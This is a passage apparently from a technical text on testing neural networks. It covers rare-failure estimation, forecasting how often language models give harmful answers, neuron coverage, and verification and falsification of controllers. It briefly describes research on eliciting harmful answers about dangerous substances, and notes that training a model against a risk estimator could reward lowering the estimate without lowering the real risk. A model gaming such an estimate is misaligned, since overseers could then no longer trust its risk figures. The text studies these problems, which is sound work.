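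Kaur assumed the harm rates in this audit, so the calculation distinguishes between suites only by their size. Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses, since XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results are probably also too favourable, because many prompts are variations on the same template. If a suite contains groups of 25 prompts and the correlation within each group is 0.1, its effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts.

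### Importance sampling

The rule of three applies when testers draw inputs at random and record only whether each one fails. Testers can get far better estimates if they know something about where failures occur. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each input to correct for this. An input x with probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing inputs, divided by the total number of draws.

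For example, let X be a standard normal variable, such as the noise in a sensor, and suppose the system fails when X exceeds 6, which has a probability of about 10^−9. If we draw from a normal distribution centred on 6 instead, half the draws are failures, each with weight e^(18 − 6X). With 10,000 draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.6% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 trillion draws for the same precision.

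The method fails if the new distribution misses some of the failures. Suppose the system also fails when X is below −6, which doubles the failure probability. Draws centred on 6 almost never fall below −6, so the tester will almost certainly still get an estimate of 10^−9, half the true value, with a small calculated standard error. The method is still unbiased, because the extremely rare draw below −6 would receive an enormous weight. If the new distribution misses every failure, the estimate is zero.

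### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* searches for failures in stages. Physicists developed it around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding, and *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to neural networks. The method needs a score for how close an input is to causing a failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the correct class's score, which reaches zero when the network's answer becomes wrong.

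1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the inputs reach.
3. Discard the other inputs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every input by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. (A further rule for accepting steps keeps the inputs in proportion to the original distribution.)
5. Go back to step 2, until the level reaches the threshold for failure. Then multiply the shares that passed each level.

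In the example with the normal variable, the levels are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20, 5.61 and 6.00. One input in ten passes the first level, and one in ten of those that pass each level also passes the next, so the probability of failure is 0.1^9, or 10^−9.

Webb and colleagues used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps between levels. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 with these settings takes eight rounds of steps, or about 80 million runs of the network. If the steps scatter the copies thoroughly, the standard error is about 9% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs to get the same standard error.

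Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 specifications for the network could be violated. Splitting found a counterexample to all 172, typically in about three seconds per specification. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with 10 billion samples and about three minutes per specification. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for a comparison. Splitting needed more steps between levels when inputs had more dimensions.

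If no failures exist, the levels keep rising indefinitely, so Webb and colleagues stop when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and return zero. They acknowledge that this cutoff can make the method miss very rare failures. The method can also miss failures that are not especially rare if the scores lead the search away from them.

The two-unit network f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has a minimum of 0.2 on the right-hand edge of the unit square. Adding a spike of the kind described earlier, centred at (0.2, 0.5) with height 2 and radius 0.001, lowers the output at that point to −0.8 and makes the network fail on 3.2 × 10^−7 of the square's area.

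Splitting starts with 10,000 random inputs, and 98% of the time none of them lands on the spike. The first level then keeps the inputs with the lowest outputs, which are all near the right-hand edge. Small steps can't take them back to the spike, because the outputs in between are too high. The levels approach 0.2 but never reach 0, so the method returns an estimate of zero. Plain sampling with the same 80 million runs would find about 26 failures on average. When scores are a poor guide, splitting can do worse than random testing without any sign of this in its output.

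### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's replies vary randomly, so a query that has produced only harmless answers may still produce a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They measure this probability for a few hundred queries and use the results to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

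The method turns each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. Along this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^−2.67 (about 0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78 (about 1.7%) for 100,000.

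Jones and colleagues tested this with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and so dangerously understated the risk.

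A smaller experiment measured harmful answers more realistically, by sampling many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for keywords. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, although these risks were higher, which left less room for large errors.

The forecasts depend on just the ten highest-scoring queries in the test, and they assume that users will send similar queries to those tested. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten scores are unaffected by the trick. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the kinds of queries change, and that real attackers may adapt. They also never checked a forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained.

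Many low-risk queries can together pose a danger, even if the riskiest query gets the most attention. A million queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 are almost certain to produce at least one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the probability that at least one of n new queries will exceed a given level of risk.

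### Estimates that don't run the network

Importance sampling and splitting both work only if the sampling produces some failures. Another approach is to calculate the failure probability from the network's weights, as a verifier would, but accept a reasonable guess where a proof would be too long. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called such calculations *heuristic arguments*. The basic rule is to presume that quantities are independent, and to revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

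The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. A few million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples. But if two of the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−12, a million times higher.

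In the two-unit network, the inputs to the ReLU units, x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 − x2, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6 when x1 and x2 are uniform. If we treat each input as normal, the average output of each ReLU is √(1/6)/√(2π), or 0.163. The estimated average of f is then 1.2 − 2 × 0.163 = 0.874. This is close to the true average of 0.867, and we can calculate it without running the network.

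The presumption of independence works less well for failures. The inputs to the two units are uncorrelated but not independent, because the two units cannot both be close to 1. Treating them as independent gives this network a failure probability of 1.7%, although branch and bound proved that it never fails. With the constant lowered to 0.9, the estimate is 6.6% and the true value is 5.25%. Both estimates are too high, but they could be too low if the units were related differently, so a heuristic argument also gives an unsound estimate.

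### A comparison on small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared these ideas on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple distributions of random text and asked how often a given word or word fragment would be the model's top choice for the next one. They selected targets with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, estimated from 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be likely to find even the most common targets.

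Two of the methods use importance sampling. One uses gradients to sample words that help cause the failure more often, choosing the word at each position independently. The other moves from one complete input to the next by replacing one word at a time, so it can find combinations of words that cause the failure only when they appear together.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activations just before the output for each input, and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the two parts are independent, so it combines every first part with every second part and counts the combinations that would produce the target. This turns the 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial samples. The fourth method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

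Both forms of importance sampling did better on average than quadratic logit decomposition, and fitting a normal distribution was barely better than guessing a constant. The form of importance sampling that treats positions independently was best on smaller models, and the form that searches for combinations was best on larger ones.

These results are less precise than they look. A target with a probability of 10^−9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" values at the rare end are uncertain by about half. The measure of error was also undefined for estimates of zero, which importance sampling often produced, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester of a real system would not have.

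*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a measure that can handle zeros and a splitting method that moves through activations rather than text. When the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, the splitting method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. One weakness of the splitting method is that it explores a distribution fitted to the activations, which may include activations that don't correspond to any text.

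Importance sampling did well here because the failures could be found. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be irreversible. No feasible search will find an input that gives a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since focused on the more basic goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. It calls the idea that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a conjecture.

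In its main form, the principle is that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output. If the algorithm has enough time to run the network N times, its typical error must be no larger than that of N random samples. It must also reason from the network's structure instead of assuming that the inputs it has tried are representative. The formal version requires accurate estimates for a whole family of related questions, because otherwise the explanation could just state the answer.

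Even if the principle is true, it does not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. If a failure has a probability far below 1/N, N random samples will almost always give an estimate of zero, and an algorithm that also returns zero is just as accurate. The hope is that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. It must also be possible to find an explanation, and a second version of the principle requires that this take no longer than training the network.

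The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for feedforward ReLU networks with random weights. The algorithm first treats the activations in each layer as normally distributed, then tracks the most important deviations from that distribution. For networks of a fixed depth, the time it needs to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the width, while the time sampling needs grows with the square of the width.

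On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples, which would almost always miss events that rare. But it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware. Matching sampling is still an open problem for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

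Training creates specific connections between units that random weights lack, so the algorithm would need to track other deviations in trained networks. The group suspects that an explanation built up during training could identify these deviations, but it has not yet shown how.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This training would also reward any change that lowers the estimate without lowering the risk. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained against it.

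## Measuring how much of a network has been tested

Tests that find no failures may still have missed parts of the system. For ordinary software, programmers measure how much the tests reached with *code coverage*. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test ran, and branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes, such as the true and false cases of an `if` statement, that at least one test produced. If a program crashes only for one particular input number, random tests will almost never run the faulty line, but a coverage report will list that line as untested.

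Guidance for the most critical avionics software adds a stricter criterion called MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", one pair of tests might keep b at 1 and c at 5 while changing a from 4 to 2.

### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage is useless for a neural network, because the code runs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every input, and what the network learned is in its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran 15 networks on ten random inputs each, and those inputs covered 100% of the code every time.

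They proposed *neuron coverage* instead, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. With each layer's outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and t = 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% to 1.5% in the three ImageNet classifiers.

An example of how the count works is the two-unit network f(x) = 0.9 − A − B, where A = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and B = ReLU(x1 − x2). Here t is 0, and the specification is again that f stays positive on the unit square.

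| Test | A | B | f | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0% |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 100% |

All four tests pass and coverage is complete, yet the network fails at (1, 0.5). The tests even include all four activation patterns. But f varies within a pattern, and each test checks only one point, whereas a verifier searches for the lowest value of f.

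A threshold of 0.9 would have exposed the fault, because f is negative whenever A or B exceeds 0.9. But choosing that threshold requires knowing roughly where the network fails.

### Finer criteria

A single threshold is easy to satisfy. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) notes that a few training inputs can be enough for 100% neuron coverage. *DeepGauge* (2018) therefore introduced criteria based on the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data. One criterion divides this range into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and the range is divided into ten sections, tests that give 0.5, 3.2 and 3.8 reach two of them. Another criterion, boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the range, such as 12.

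Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover a pair if both neurons switch on or off between the tests and no other neuron in the first neuron's layer does. This should show that the first neuron independently affects the second.

In an example from the paper, a pair of neurons counts as covered even though switching off the first isn't enough to switch off the second. The first neuron's input falls from 0.4 to −1 and the second's from 0.8 to −14. Switching off the first neuron lowers the second's input only to 0, which still counts as "on". The rest of the fall comes from a neighbouring neuron, whose output rises from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a weight of −7. The criterion doesn't count this change because the neighbour's input was exactly 0 in the first test, so the neighbour is "on" in both tests. Sun and colleagues add three further criteria,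 some of which track changes in value as well as switches.

Finer criteria also take more computation. Neuron coverage needs one comparison per neuron for each test. The pair criterion compares the whole activation patterns of every pair of tests, which is about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tests.

### Generating tests without labels

A coverage measure can also guide the search for new tests. DeepXplore does this with several networks trained for the same task:

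1. Take an input that all the networks classify in the same way.
2. Pick one network at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Use gradients to change the input so that the chosen network becomes less confident in the shared answer, the others become more confident, and the neuron's output rises.
4. Correct each change to keep the input realistic, for example by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount.
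5. When the networks disagree, save the input, update the coverage and continue with another input.

If two networks assign different classes to the same input, at least one of them is wrong, so the tool can detect errors without knowing the correct class. From 2,000 starting inputs, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The tool misses errors that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data probably share many.

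Pei and colleagues also ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage goal. In three comparisons, including the goal raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They consider this worthwhile because the tests became more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how much each image differed from its starting image, and a larger difference doesn't necessarily expose a different fault.

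*Metamorphic testing* needs only one network. Its oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the network's outputs on two related inputs must compare. For example, a slight change in lighting must not change the predicted class, so the altered image doesn't need a label.

For steering, many slightly different angles are acceptable, so requiring identical answers would cause false alarms. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, describe how the tool DeepTest handles this when it adds rain or fog to road photographs. The network passes if

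(h − a)² ≤ λE

where h is the recorded human steering angle for the original photograph, a is the network's angle for the altered one, E is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs, and λ sets the tolerance. If E is 4 square degrees and λ is 5, the network may be off by up to √20, or about 4.5 degrees. A larger λ causes fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

Sometimes a tester can check every case. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an image has at most 510 versions in which every pixel is brighter or darker by the same amount. The tool VeriVis applies the same idea to rotations. Rotating a digital photograph by up to five degrees can produce only finitely many distinct images, so testing them all proves the relation for that photograph.

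A network can satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for example by calling a dog a cat in every light. The relation itself can also be wrong if the change is too large. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that many of the images generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest were driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles, which nobody could work out from a white image.

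### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Early studies supported coverage criteria by showing that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) disputes that this result supports the criteria. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse. A search for adversarial examples can therefore succeed whether or not it raises coverage, and the paper attributes the faults found in earlier studies mainly to that search.

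Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. They took two standard attacks, one of them PGD, and added a term that rewards even activation across the neurons of a layer. By varying the weight of this term from 0 to 100,000, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. Each set had 100 images, so differences in size could not affect the results. For eight networks and four thresholds, they then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three desirable properties, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong:

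| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the predictions cover the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The sign of the correlation was also hard to predict. For the same attack and threshold, the correlation between coverage and attack success was 0.76 on a network with ten hidden layers and −0.23 on a similar network with five.

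Another experiment shows how pursuing coverage can distort a test set. The researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, the digit whose unaltered images tend to activate the most neurons.

These results are strong evidence against making neuron coverage a goal of the search, but weaker evidence about test sets that have high coverage for other reasons. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the weight of the extra term grew, but almost any second goal would interfere with an attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not claim that neuron coverage is useless, and they stress that they measured correlation, not causation. They also checked DeepXplore's own tests and found no strong correlation between coverage and any of the three properties.

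In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided tool and found that higher coverage did not bring a matching improvement in quality. The gradient-based attack PGD was also more effective than the tool. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), also found gradient-based tests more effective, but retraining on them did not repair the defects that coverage-guided tests had found. This is a good reason to keep some coverage-guided tests, even if they find fewer failures.

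### Replies and a newer criterion

Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage, like neuron coverage, may not correlate with finding defects, and programmers still use it. But a programmer can usually read an unexecuted line and work out which input would reach it, whereas an inactive neuron rarely has such a clear meaning.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) give a better reply to the critics in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. They argue that coverage shouldn't be expected to measure how well tests reveal faults. A test set made up only of unusual cases may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested. This is right, but it also means that high coverage is no evidence that the tests would have found the failures.

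The same paper criticises a criterion from 2023 called neural coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10 for a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls despite the extra tests. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers coverage, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The variance is 62.5 if the tests with 5 and −5 come first, because all four count, but 100 if they come last and are ignored. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower coverage by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

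Even a well-behaved coverage criterion can count only features that the network has learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If neither set contains photographs taken in fog, the tests may activate every neuron without showing how the network performs in fog.

### Coverage in language models

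*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven criteria on transformer language models. The largest model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

One experiment tested whether coverage rises because a test exposes an error or merely because the test is new. For the classification tasks, it used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and two altered versions of them. One version contained small changes that left the model's answer the same, and the other contained changes that made it wrong. In models that generate text word by word, adding the texts with harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points, and adding those with harmful changes raised it by 22.1. Repeated runs suggest that this difference is not due to chance, but it is too small to be of much use. Over all the criteria and models, the average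 advantage of the harmful changes was 0.32%.

Neuron coverage with a low threshold had almost no room to rise. The original texts already activated between 96.6% and 100% of the neurons.

The coverage criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage rose with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance of classes in 30 of 33. Guiding test generation with coverage produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% more according to the paper's abstract, 3.35% according to its introduction).

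Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the words or word fragments in a text, which keeps the computation manageable but can hide a brief response. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 on one fragment and 0 on 99 others averages 0.05. The errors in these experiments were also mostly wrong labels, such as the wrong topic for a news story, so the experiments don't show how well coverage would track harmful replies.

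### What an uncovered neuron can reveal

A low coverage figure points to something untested. Pei and colleagues found that in three small digit classifiers, between 16% and 42% of the neurons stayed below the threshold of 0.75 on all 10,000 test images. Some of those neurons may respond to kinds of input that the test set lacks, but others may never reach the threshold on any valid input, in which case the gap is harmless. Bound propagation can sometimes prove that a neuron never reaches the threshold, by showing that its highest possible output is below it.

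Following up such a gap can expose a fault that ordinary tests miss. Let f(x) = 1 − 2T(x) for x between 0 and 1, where T is a narrow spike that has height 1 at x = 0.5 and is zero beyond a distance r = 0.0001. If f must stay positive, it fails only near 0.5. One way to build the spike is

T(x) = ReLU(1 − (ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x))/r)

Tests at 0 and 1 activate the two inner units, but the outer unit stays off in every test that misses the spike. Coverage therefore stops at two thirds, and the tester can see that the outer unit still needs testing. Gradients of f don't help an attack find the spike, because f is flat outside it. But the input to the outer unit rises steadily towards 0.5, so a search that tries to activate this unit finds the fault.

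The same spike can also be built as

T(x) = (ReLU(x − 0.5 + r) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5 − r))/r

Now a single test at x = 1 activates all three units. Neuron coverage is 100%, although the function and its fault are the same as before. Counting activation patterns would still expose the gap, because no test has activated the first unit without the third. But larger networks have far too many patterns to go through, and most of the untested ones may be impossible or harmless.

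## Testing robots and automated vehicles

A neural network that drives a car affects its own future inputs. If it steers a little too far left, the next camera image shows the road from a position that may never have occurred in training. A *policy* is a network, or a program containing one, that repeatedly turns observations into actions. The policy, the machine and the surroundings form a *closed loop*, so a tester has to judge whole runs instead of single outputs.

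Small errors can add up over a run. Suppose a policy that imitates human demonstrations makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps. If it always recovers at once, a run contains 0.1 bad steps on average. If the first mistake takes the robot into situations that the demonstrations never covered, and every later step is also bad, the average is about 5. A test that grades the policy on recorded images, one at a time, gives the same score in both cases.

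A policy's error on recorded actions can be a poor guide to its performance on a robot. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) compared two versions of a policy that folds towels. The version with more training had an error on recorded actions only 16% lower, but it succeeded in 92% of trials on the robot, compared with 56% for the other.

Trials on hardware are slow because each one can take minutes and a person has to reset the scene. A failed trial can also break the robot or hurt someone.

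The specification has to describe the environment as well. The allowed set X contains images for an image classifier, but starting positions and disturbances for a controller. The controller's result also depends on the equations for how the machine moves, so a proof or a simulated test applies only to the system those equations describe.

### Proofs about controllers

Sound verification of closed loops usually relies on *reachability analysis*, which follows a whole set of states through time:

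1. Start with a box that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose every action the network might take in that box.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine might reach before the network acts again.
4. Repeat from the new set until the time limit.

If the sets never touch an unsafe region, the controller is safe in the model. But each round starts from a set that is already slightly too large. If every round makes the set 10% too wide, 50 rounds make it about 117 times too wide.

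Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks of this kind in a yearly competition. The machine being controlled, called the plant, had at most 12 state variables, such as positions, speeds and angles. The table lists some of the results:

| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
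| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s | CORA proved it in 412 s and CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| Robot navigation, adversarial training | 4 | The same | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Climb to a set height and stay near it | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Airplane | 12 | Keep the sideways position and three angles within limits for 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 s |
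| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool decided it |

Training made a large difference to the navigation robot, as it did for image classifiers. On the docking benchmark, CORA's reachable set grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. JuliaReach, the third tool tried on the quadrotor, proved the requirement only after the ranges of six starting values were each cut from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

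A pendulum benchmark shows that a verification result can depend on how often the controller acts. Three tools proved that the controller keeps the pendulum within its limits, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. But immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, and the benchmark's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so immrax analyzed a different system and both results can be correct.

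None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, so none of them processed camera images. Engineers have to rely on tests for robot policies such as OpenVLA, which takes images and written instructions and has 7 billion parameters.

### Falsification

*Falsification* is the closed-loop counterpart of an adversarial attack. It simulates runs and searches for one that breaks a requirement. The requirement is a formula in a *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about time such as "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, the speed is below 120". The search works as follows:

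1. Describe the possible inputs with a few numbers. For a car, these might be the throttle and brake settings in each five-second interval.
2. Pick values for these numbers and simulate the run.
3. Compute the *robustness* of the run, the margin by which it satisfies the requirement.
4. Let an optimiser choose new values that should lower the margin, and simulate again.
5. Stop when the margin is negative, because that run is a counterexample, or when the budget runs out.

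For the speed requirement, the margin is the smallest value of 120 − v(t) during the 20 seconds. A run with a top speed of 112 has a margin of 8, and a run with a top speed of 60 has a margin of 60, so the optimiser can use the margin to rank runs by how close they came to failure. The margin of "always a" is the minimum of a's margin over time, and the margin of "eventually a" is the maximum. The margin of "a and b" is the smaller of the two margins, and the margin of "a or b" is the larger. "If a, then b" means "not a, or b", so its margin is the larger of −(margin of a) and the margin of b.

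Problems arise when a formula mixes units. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, give the example of a robot that must keep its hand above a height of 0.25 whenever a contact sensor reads more than 100. If the sensor reads 20 throughout a run, the margin is 80. If the robot touches an object at a height of 0.24, the margin is −0.01. The margin an optimiser works with therefore changes enormously when the robot makes contact, but hardly at all when its hand moves up or down.

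Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compared eight falsification tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One task was to make a simulated car with an automatic transmission break the speed requirement above, with inputs that could change at most every five seconds:

| Method | Trials that found a violation | Average simulations in those trials |
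|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee (tree search over the formula) | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro (asks GPT-5 for inputs) | 10 of 10 | 1 |

Reaching 120 probably requires nearly full throttle and almost no braking throughout, which independent random choices rarely produce. GPT-5 saw the signal names, so it could guess the answer without searching.

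Random inputs sometimes work well. They made the engine violate a speed limit in all ten trials, after 19 simulations on average. They also exposed violations in all ten trials of a neural controller for a levitating magnet, although this took 277 simulations, compared with 53 for the best tool. Nobody found a violation in the recurrent network that controls a steam condenser, so the network may be safe or the searches may have been too weak.

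The organisers replayed the submitted counterexamples on a separate platform. It rejected some runs because the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and rounding in the exported files had raised inputs just under that limit to exactly 61.2.

One tool, Part-X, also gives 95% confidence bounds on the share of inputs that fail. In a benchmark with five cars in a line, each gap had to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Part-X found violations in all ten trials but put both bounds on the failing share at zero. Random sampling found a violation in six of ten trials, which implies roughly one failure in 1,400 simulations, so the upper bound is clearly too low. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, Part-X relies on a statistical model to estimate the margin between simulated points, so its bounds can be wrong if that model fits badly.

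If each simulation takes hours, the search can run on a faster approximation instead. For example, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns equations for the system's motion, uses them to search for violations, and tries each candidate on the original system. Candidates that turn out to be false alarms help correct the learned equations.

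### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return a failing run that requires a very unlikely combination of events. In 2015, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced *adaptive stress testing*, which instead searches for the most likely failure. The tester supplies a probability distribution for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the disturbances step by step. The algorithm receives a reward of log p(x) for each disturbance x, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The run with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable failing run.

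Suppose a drone hovers 2 metres from a wall and its controller fails to correct for drift. Each second, the wind moves it a normally distributed distance x towards or away from the wall, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a run is −Σx²/(2 × 0.1²), which we use as its score. A single 2-metre gust would cause a crash, but its score is −200. A push of 8 centimetres towards the wall in each of 25 seconds would also cause a crash, and its score is −8, so it is e^192 times as likely. Engineers should therefore worry about steady drift rather than a single extreme gust.

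Testers cannot tell from this run how often the drone crashes. The chance that it has drifted at least 2 metres towards the wall after 25 seconds is about 1 in 32,000, which is the combined probability of many different runs. Estimating that figure takes importance sampling or multilevel splitting. Mistakes in the assumed distributions also affect the search. If the tester assumes that gusts are independent when real wind blows steadily from one side, the true risk is much higher than the calculated one.

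Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their method treats the system as a black box and needs to control only the simulator's random number generator to steer the search. A later version of the method looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not, so engineers can check whether an updated system has new faults.

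### Twenty trials on a robot

Research papers often report a robot policy's success rate from only 10 to 60 trials. If a policy succeeds in 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, the policy would succeed 18 or more times in only about 2.5% of such tests. A result of 18 or fewer would be about as rare if the true rate were 99%.

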